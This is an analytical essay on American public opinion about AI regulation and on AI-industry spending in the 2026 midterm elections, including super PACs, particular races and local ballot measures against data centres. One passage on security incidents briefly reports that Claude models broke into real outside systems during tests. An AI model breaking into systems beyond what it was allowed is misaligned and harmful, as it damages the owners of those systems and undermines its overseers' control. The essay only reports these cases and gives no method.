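Members of Congress answer to voters as well as to companies, and more voters use AI every year. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and so do most heavy users. There is little sign that support for limits has fallen as chatbots have spread, though a popular product can turn its customers into allies against regulation. In 2015, for example, the ride-hailing company Uber urged its New York riders to oppose a cap on its growth, and the city dropped the plan.

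### Use and concern since 2021

In February 2026 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected it to be bad. Almost two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent too slowly.

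The two usage figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would probably have said yes to the first question and no to the second, so the change in wording may hide some of the growth.

Other surveys also show rapid growth in AI use. The research institute NORC asked Americans three times in 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Between April and November, the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent.

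Pew has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table combines the answers, from Pew Research Center (2026), with Pew's figures for ChatGPT. The wording of the ChatGPT question also changed in 2026.

| | Have used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not yet released | 37% |
| 2022 | not asked | 38% |
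| 2023 | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous but fewer than one in five adults had tried it. Use then more than doubled, but concern barely changed. ChatGPT's fame may well have alarmed people, but its wider use seems to have neither reassured nor further alarmed them.

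The flat total combines different trends by age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among younger adults was still climbing in June 2026. Among adults under 30, 48 percent expect AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those over 50. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain young people's wariness, since adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT.

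There is stronger evidence that public demand for AI regulation is high than that it has grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65 percent of respondents said too little. In June and July, 68 percent did, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

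### What heavy users think about regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down the answers of the 1,320 adults in the summer survey by how often they used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users a few times at most.

| | Non-users (253 people) | Light users (583) | Heavy users (483) |
|---|---|---|---|
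| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy AI users are more satisfied with current regulation than other Americans, but only 6 percent of them think the government has gone too far, half the share among non-users. If every American shared heavy users' views, the proportion wanting more regulation would fall only from 68 to 63 percent. The difference between parties is larger. 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

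Even the eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance, because the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about nine points. The spring survey, of 1,330 people, found a similar pattern (67 percent of non-users, 70 percent of light users and 60 percent of heavy users). But 1,241 people took part in both surveys, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

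Heavy users have a much better opinion of AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this gap remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. The gap disappears on questions about jobs and privacy. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still worry about how the company behind it uses those emails.

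Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports similar results from a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Among daily users, 48 percent were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Fewer than one adult in ten would let AI make the final decision on a job, a loan or parole without human supervision. Of all adults surveyed, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The respondents came from a pool of people who take online surveys, not a random sample of the population, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

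Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 43 percent of those who expected AI to be very good for the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### Why comparing users with non-users can mislead

People's opinions of AI affect whether they use it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they stayed away from chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy were the next most common. Some of the difference in opinion between users and non-users must therefore have existed before the users tried AI.

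An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 adults trust AI, and half of those 500 want more regulation. The other 500 distrust it, and 80 percent of them want more regulation. Using AI changes nobody's mind. In the first year, 350 of the trusting adults and 150 of the distrustful ones use AI. In the second year, 450 and 300 do.

| Share wanting more regulation | Year 1 | Year 2 |
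|---|---|---|
| Users | 59% | 62% |
| Non-users | 71% | 74% |
| All adults | 65% | 65% |

Support for regulation is 12 points lower among users than among non-users in both years, although using AI doesn't affect anyone's opinion. Support also seems to rise in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who started using AI in the second year supported regulation more than earlier users did but less than the remaining non-users did, so their move from one group to the other raised the average in both.

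Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, and their average view moved 3.4 points towards "too little" regulation in four months, but the margin of error (from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1) includes no change. This average covers the whole panel, so to test the effect of using AI, researchers would have to separate the people who took it up between the two interviews from the rest. Annenberg also found that people's use of AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed a local data centre in the summer, which is weak evidence against the idea that using AI makes people more tolerant of the industry.

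An experiment would be better still. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for six months, then compare the two halves' views on regulation. Because the halves would be chosen at random, they should differ only in their chatbot use.

### Knowledge of AI and support for rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked people to rate how much they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

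They then used a regression to estimate how this score varies with each personal characteristic when the others stay the same. The model gives each country its own starting level, so it compares people with others in their own country. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company, scored 0.26 points higher than those who did not. Age, education and income mattered about as much as seeing AI as a risk. The model explains about 15 percent of the variation in scores.

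Lundgren and Tallberg's model includes knowledge of AI but not use of it, and knowledge is a poor proxy for use. In the Rutgers survey, daily users correctly judged an average of 49 percent of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48 percent for all adults, although 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics. The model's coefficients also don't establish that knowledge affects support for regulation, because a person who already favours regulation may read more about AI. The comparison of users with non-users has the same weakness.

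The second half of the study avoids that weakness because it is an experiment. Each person compared nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI, with features that varied at random. Among Americans, a proposal was 17 percentage points more likely to be chosen if its purpose was to protect people's safety rather than to promote innovation, and 3 points more likely if government authorities rather than technology companies wrote the rules. The preference for safety was stronger in Britain and Germany (22 and 21 points) and close to zero in China and India.

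When Americans had to choose between safety and innovation, they leaned clearly towards safety. This answers one objection to polls on AI, that people readily support regulation when the questions don't mention its drawbacks.

### Whether good news about AI weakens support for rules

A successful company can advertise, and journalists write about its achievements. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effects of such messages in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They preregistered their predictions, then randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI can save energy, and two read that it consumes a great deal of energy. Within each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

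On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts moved people about 21 points toward believing that AI helps the environment, and the negative texts moved them 29 points away. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed only about a fifth as much. It was 42 in the group that read nothing, 4.2 points lower in the group that read positive texts, and 5.4 points higher in the group that read negative ones.

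Brodeur and colleagues say in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points, and if the messages had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. For the rise in support after negative messages, the equivalent figure is 2.7 percent, which meets the standard. The positive text from a journalist also lowered support by a statistically significant 6 points, while the one from a scientist did not lower it significantly.

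The positive texts were more effective at promoting AI, raising people's stated willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points and their support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15. Even after reading them, people on average favoured stricter regulation. The experiment tested single short texts about the environment, so it may not show how years of advertising or using a chatbot affect opinion.

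### Jobs, party politics and security incidents

Since wider use does not explain the trend in concern well, other causes need consideration.

Young adults, the age group whose general concern about AI kept growing, also became more likely to expect job losses. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans overall expected AI to cut jobs. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace workers, and 68 percent thought they were encouraging its use to make tasks easier.

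Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that research finds AI job losses are much rarer than people think, and attributes some of the pessimism to alarming headlines. But worry about jobs affects opinion whether or not it is justified, and that worry is partly a result of AI's commercial success. Employees notice that businesses buy coding assistants to do work they would otherwise pay people to do.

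Party politics has moved opinion a great deal, though the national averages do not show it. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the Rutgers researchers found, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, while the average for all adults stayed at about 46 percent. Over the same two years, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained it. The change of president in January 2025 is the most likely reason. The parties were less divided over policy, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

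Security incidents fit the timing of the change in opinion least well. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, and between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September.

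Pew last measured concern in June and Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, both before the public knew about these incidents. The Rutgers survey found that the share of Americans angry about AI had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024, but the incidents can hardly explain that rise, because the survey ended on 1 August and overlapped with only the earliest news.

The incidents may have changed opinion since then. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where dramatic events such as the Fukushima disaster have strongly affected people's views on regulation. AI incidents might first affect how much people care about regulation, because a large majority already supports it.

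### Favouring a rule and voting on it

Political scientists call the importance voters give to an issue its salience. A voter can tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI more strictly but then choose a candidate because of food prices, in which case the voter's opinion on AI has no effect on who wins.

Suppose a legislator's district has 100,000 voters who share the country's views, so that 68,000 think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8,000 think it has done too much. If 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would change their vote over the issue (both percentages are invented), the legislator would gain 1,360 votes and lose 1,600 by voting for a strict AI law. That is a net loss of 240 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than eight to one.

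If a serious accident doubled the share of supporters who would change their vote, from 2 to 4 percent, the law would gain the legislator 2,720 votes without anyone having to change sides. Polls that measure only whether people favour regulation would not detect this, the most important effect of such an accident.

AI was probably a low-priority issue for American voters in the summer of 2026. A comment under the forum post *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers* cites an August Marquette Law School poll in which Americans named inflation and the cost of living as the most important issue, followed by the economy. Voters can still act on AI out of concern about the cost of living or the economy. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. Opposition to local data centres then rose 12 points in four months, while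 views on regulation hardly changed.

Voters who care deeply about AI also have little reason to switch parties over it until they see a difference between the candidates. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled various issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said she would have done about the same, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that this gave either party an opportunity to set itself apart.

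### Why wide support has produced few federal laws

Although two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, partly because the issue has low salience and partly because "more regulation" can mean many different things. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead, 52 percent of Americans chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent weren't sure. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors split over this question, and public opinion gave them little guidance.

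Many people who want AI rules doubt that the government can write good ones. In February 2026, two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Legislators can expect little credit for passing a law that most voters think will not work.

The people closest to lawmaking may also want AI regulation less. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation by a margin about 8.5 points smaller than people with none of these advantages. Most members of Congress, their staff and lobbyists have these advantages. The figure pools all seven countries, so the American gap may differ.

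These obstacles matter more because a determined minority can stop most federal bills. The industry faces the same difficulty when it wants a new law, as it did with federal preemption of state laws. Broad but mild support for regulation may therefore do more to protect existing state laws than to create federal ones.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) is more hopeful about public opinion. Like Dickinson, it describes a cycle in which public alarm over a new technology leads to regulation, citing cars, television and the internet as examples. The history of cars supports the argument but also shows that the cycle can take decades. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress didn't pass the first comprehensive national car safety law until 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped turn a familiar danger into a political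 issue.

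## The 2026 US midterm elections: industry money and voters

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI investors, executives and one frontier developer, Anthropic, had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the results, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Some donors supported AI regulation and others opposed it. Many voters were more concerned about the data centres that companies wanted to build near their homes.

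### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future started in August 2025, aiming to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter set of federal rules. By the end of March 2026, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reports that the group had raised about $126 million by late October, including $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm. Trackers that show about $75 million appear to leave out the firm's gift.

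Not all of this money came from AI products. Andreessen and Horowitz, who are also among the biggest donors to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, could have afforded these gifts without ChatGPT. But the AI boom gave their firm, which has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, much more to protect. Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, is a clearer case of a product's success leading to political donations.

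Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods and shares a strategist with it, Josh Vlasto. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races. They spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto. Their candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which they spent at least $100,000, and other politicians noticed.

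The AI version has one affiliate that supports Democrats, Think Big, and one that supports Republicans, American Mission, so that it can have allies in whichever party wins. Its advertisements mostly discuss issues voters already care about, such as immigration and the cost of living, and often don't mention AI. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements and does not have to disclose its donors.

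### Public First

Crypto companies faced no rival from their own industry in 2024. In late 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Public First has a similar structure to Leading the Future, with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, above them.

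Anthropic pledged $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026. By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That would make Anthropic's share a quarter, but Scripps News (2026) reported that it was half. Both reports can be right only if Anthropic gave about another $20 million later. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network, and several Anthropic employees gave six-figure sums.

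Anthropic gave money on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to an Intercept investigation summarised by HR NEWS (2026). The condition has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and research, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

### Reconciling the totals

NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, by the group's own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, show much lower totals. They list independent expenditures, meaning spending on messages for or against a named federal candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign. The table combines data from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* (2026) and four pages of an election tracker from the publication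 Transformer: *Think Big* (2026), *Building the Future* (2026), *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Network | Super PAC | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big (Democrats) | $18.8 million |
| | American Mission (Republicans) | $16.3 million |
| | Building the Future (supporters of data centres) | $2.5 million |
| | Total | $37.6 million |
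| Public First | Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democrats) | $18.5 million |
| | Defending Our Values PAC (Republicans) | $7.9 million |
| | Total | $26.4 million |

Public First spent more according to the groups' headline totals, but Leading the Future spent about $11 million more according to federal records.

The federal records leave out state elections and most issue advertising. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and Build American AI spent over $5 million on advertisements praising data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. These account for less than half of the $16 million gap. Public First's gap is about $37 million. Some of its help took other forms. For example, NDTV Profit counts California's Scott Wiener among the new House members elected with the group's support, but the federal records show no spending on him by its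 super PACs.

Neither network was among the election's biggest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### Winners in safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them (85 percent) won seats in Congress. Public First backed 17, and ten (59 percent) won seats. These success rates are a poor measure of the money's effect, because Leading the Future supported many candidates who were almost certain to win.

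Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50 percent chance (both probabilities are invented). The expected number of winners would be 38 + 4 = 42. A group could therefore match Leading the Future's record without changing any results.

Donors may still benefit from backing a sure winner, who might give them a sympathetic hearing afterwards or help block a bill. But candidates don't always side with the donors who backed them. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million of support, called for federal guardrails.

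### Meta's state committees

Meta concentrated on state elections because the states were writing most of the rules on AI. It announced $45 million for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that the first committee aimed partly to counter state efforts to regulate AI.

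*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that by June 2026 Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, on races in Texas and Illinois, and that the two large funds were dormant. The committees may have spent more before November. Even unspent, $65 million could influence state legislators, because state campaigns usually cost much less than congressional ones, but nobody can measure how many bills legislators decided not to introduce because of it.

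### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The winner of the Democratic primary was almost sure to win the seat.

The first advertisement against Bores departed from the crypto industry's approach by criticising his wish to regulate AI at state level. Later ones attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left the company because of its work for the agency. He also thought the AI industry had helped him by openly naming him as a threat.

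Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, and the Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. That $23 million is more than a third of the two networks' recorded spending of $64 million in the table above. At least two smaller committees also supported Bores and had spent about $2.5 million by early June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Counting that as money against Bores, outside spending was roughly equal, at about $18 million on each side.

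Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June, with 35 percent to Lasher's 39.1 percent when 85 percent of votes had been counted. Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, which could easily add four points in a Democratic primary.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Candidates in crowded primaries often start low and rise as voters learn their names, so the early polls are weak evidence that the attacks helped him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network had polls supporting its own side during the campaign.

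The effect of Leading the Future's attack on Bores is hard to isolate because the attack also caused much of the response. Without it, Public First might not have spent $15 million on one Assembly member, and Bores would have had less publicity. Comparing his result with how he would have done with no attack but the same $15 million of support would exaggerate the harm. The $8 million of hostile advertising quite possibly left him better off, though he may also have won without it.

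The industry gained little in policy whichever is right, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The better argument for the spending comes from an observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), who thought that a single junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

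After the race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. The networks then largely withdrew from contested races. The Intercept's analysis, published a few days before the election, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election contests.

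### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The main exception was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026. His sister, Darline Graham, was appointed to the seat and won the Republican nomination with President Trump's support. Her Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a paediatrician. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1998.

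Graham supported data centres as a matter of national security, while Andrews wanted a two-year pause in approving new ones, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Korean correspondent 이 in *친데이터센터 슈퍼팩, 중간선거 공화당 후보 지원 본격화*. Building the Future, a new arm of the Leading the Future network, began advertising for Graham on 17 October. News reports just after the election put the network's spending on her at $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races added $5 million.

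Andrews won by 51.1 to 47 percent, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Win South Carolina Senate as Lindsey Graham’s Sister Flops*. Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but the race was unusual in too many other ways to support that conclusion. Graham had never held elected office, and in a debate before the nomination she answered a question about Taiwan by saying that national security was "not my thing".

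Republicans were also divided. Wilson and Adcox (2026), in *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years*, report that supporters of Ralph Norman, whom Graham had beaten for the nomination, urged conservatives to write in his name. The write-in votes alone did not decide the result, because Graham would still have lost by 2.2 points if she had received the entire 1.9 percent that went to candidates other than the two leaders. But some angry Republicans may have voted for Andrews or stayed at home. Andrews also campaigned on health care and petrol prices, issues that hurt Republicans everywhere.

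A 4.1-point lead disappears if about two voters in a hundred change sides. Graham's inexperience, the party feud and data centres could each have moved that many, so the result is not enough to separate their effects. None of them alone is likely to explain the whole change from an 18-point Republican win to a Democratic one.

The race is also poor evidence that industry money does not work, because Graham might have lost by more without it. Outside groups spend more when a candidate they favour is in trouble, so their spending looks ineffective in races like this one, just as it looks effective in safe seats.

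### How data centres became a local issue

The AI industry's largest problem with voters in 2026 was data centers. The hyperscalers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build them, often in places where few people had an opinion about frontier models.

Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. A large data centre can require new power lines and power stations, and other customers may pay part of the cost. Many centres use water for cooling. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent of respondents, and 52 percent of Republicans, opposed construction in their own communities. Asked for their reasons, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed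 distrust of AI or its makers.

Polls differ on how large the opposition is, partly because they treat undecided people differently. 이 reports that Gallup found 71 percent against local construction and 27 percent for it in March, while YouGov found 63 percent against and 19 percent for it in August. Among people who took a side, 72 percent were opposed in Gallup's poll and 77 percent in YouGov's, so YouGov's lower overall figure does not indicate weaker opposition. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise in opposition, to 61 percent by the summer, according to Desjardins in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

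Olson's theory helps to explain why this opposition had more effect than general support for AI regulation. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $50 million a year and cost 5,000 nearby households $1,000 each (invented figures). The owner has ten times as much at stake as the households combined, but $1,000 is enough to bring people to a council meeting, and the councillors need their votes. A catastrophe caused by a future model would harm people far more, but the danger is uncertain, everyone shares it, and no town council can do much about it.

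Politicians responded quickly. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits. While Trump was praising data centres, a group tied to his super PAC sent a mailer attacking a North Carolina Democrat for being "open to large AI data centers", according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers*.

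### The ballot measures

In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the year. On 3 November alone, voters in ten states decided 41, and 40 of the results favoured limits, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

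Published totals vary because they cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's full-year count, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. Some early reports counted only 33 restrictions because about a dozen results had not come in.

Few of the measures banned data centres outright. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, capped a centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Voters in Maine adopted a 180-day moratorium. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

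These votes are strong evidence of local opinion because they had no party labels and the question was not about Trump. But the 40 out of 41 result is less representative than it looks, because opponents collected the signatures for many of the votes, and towns that welcome data centres have little reason to hold one.

Voters' restrictions on data centres will probably have a modest effect on AI development at first. A 25-megawatt cap rules out projects like Meta's Prometheus, which is designed to reach about 40 times that size, but companies can build elsewhere, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable because they will face less new competition, so the restrictions could benefit the companies that built first.

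State governments can do much more. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised a data centre moratorium in Texas, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Even that would be a crude way to regulate AI, because it would restrict a centre that serves advertisements as much as one that trains a frontier model, and it would not require anyone to test the model.

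### The exit poll and the national swing

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, who report this breakdown in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as being about data centres, while other reports say it also covered AI. The wording matters because a voter worried about losing a job to AI might answer the two versions differently.

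The question did not make voters choose between issues, so a majority could call several of them major. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. The 56 percent could also include both supporters and opponents of data centres. Most presumably opposed them, because 76 percent said they would oppose one in their community, but a construction worker who wanted the jobs could also have answered "crucial".

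Democrats won control of both houses, and several of their winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, whom crypto money had helped defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate by beating the Republican Jon Husted in Ohio. Republican strategists had warned that data centres were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Egger in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers*.

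But Democrats would probably have gained seats even if no data centres had been built. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. Newsbomb's *Αμερικανικές εκλογές* reports that in the same NBC exit poll, 43 percent said they had voted to oppose Trump and 16 percent to support him.

There is some evidence that the issue helped them further. In the August survey that TPM described, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. It is unclear which caused the other, because people who had already turned against Trump may have adopted their new party's view of a technology he promoted. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, yet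 still voted mainly for Republicans.

Abbott's defeat does not fit either explanation neatly. If voters cared mostly about data centres, halting permits should have helped him, although Hinojosa told them his pause was "in name only". His position would not have mattered if the national mood decided everything. A better test would be whether Democrats who campaigned against data centres gained more votes since 2024 than Democrats in similar districts who did not.

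### A divided industry

Callander hoped that a politically divided industry would lobby against itself and tell policymakers things that a united industry would withhold. AI companies were divided in 2026. Anthropic helped fund Public First, while OpenAI's president helped fund an opposing network, and the two networks supported rival candidates for a House seat in Florida.

Some OpenAI employees gave money to Bores even though their company's president was paying for the attacks on him. By 4 June, Bores had received 21 contributions worth $57,500 from OpenAI employees and 56 worth $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

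The split weakened the industry's political power. In February 2026 Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher rules, said that members of both parties feared a repeat of Fairshake's success. After the election Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expected politicians to fear voters more than the industry's money. Both men work for organisations that would welcome this change, but a candidate who angered Leading the Future in 2026 could at least expect help from other groups.

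Policymakers and voters learned less from the conflict than Callander hoped. Much of the advertising was not about AI, and both networks concealed some of their finances. Public First Action campaigns for transparency but passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the original donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* accuses the other side's Think Big and American Mission of hiding how they spent their money by paying nearly all of it to one newly created company each.

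The division is also narrower than the one Callander proposed, because both networks got most of their known funding from the rich part of the industry. They disagreed about rules for models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same interest on data centres, the issue that brought voters to the polls, because both have promised to pay for far more computing power than anyone has yet built.
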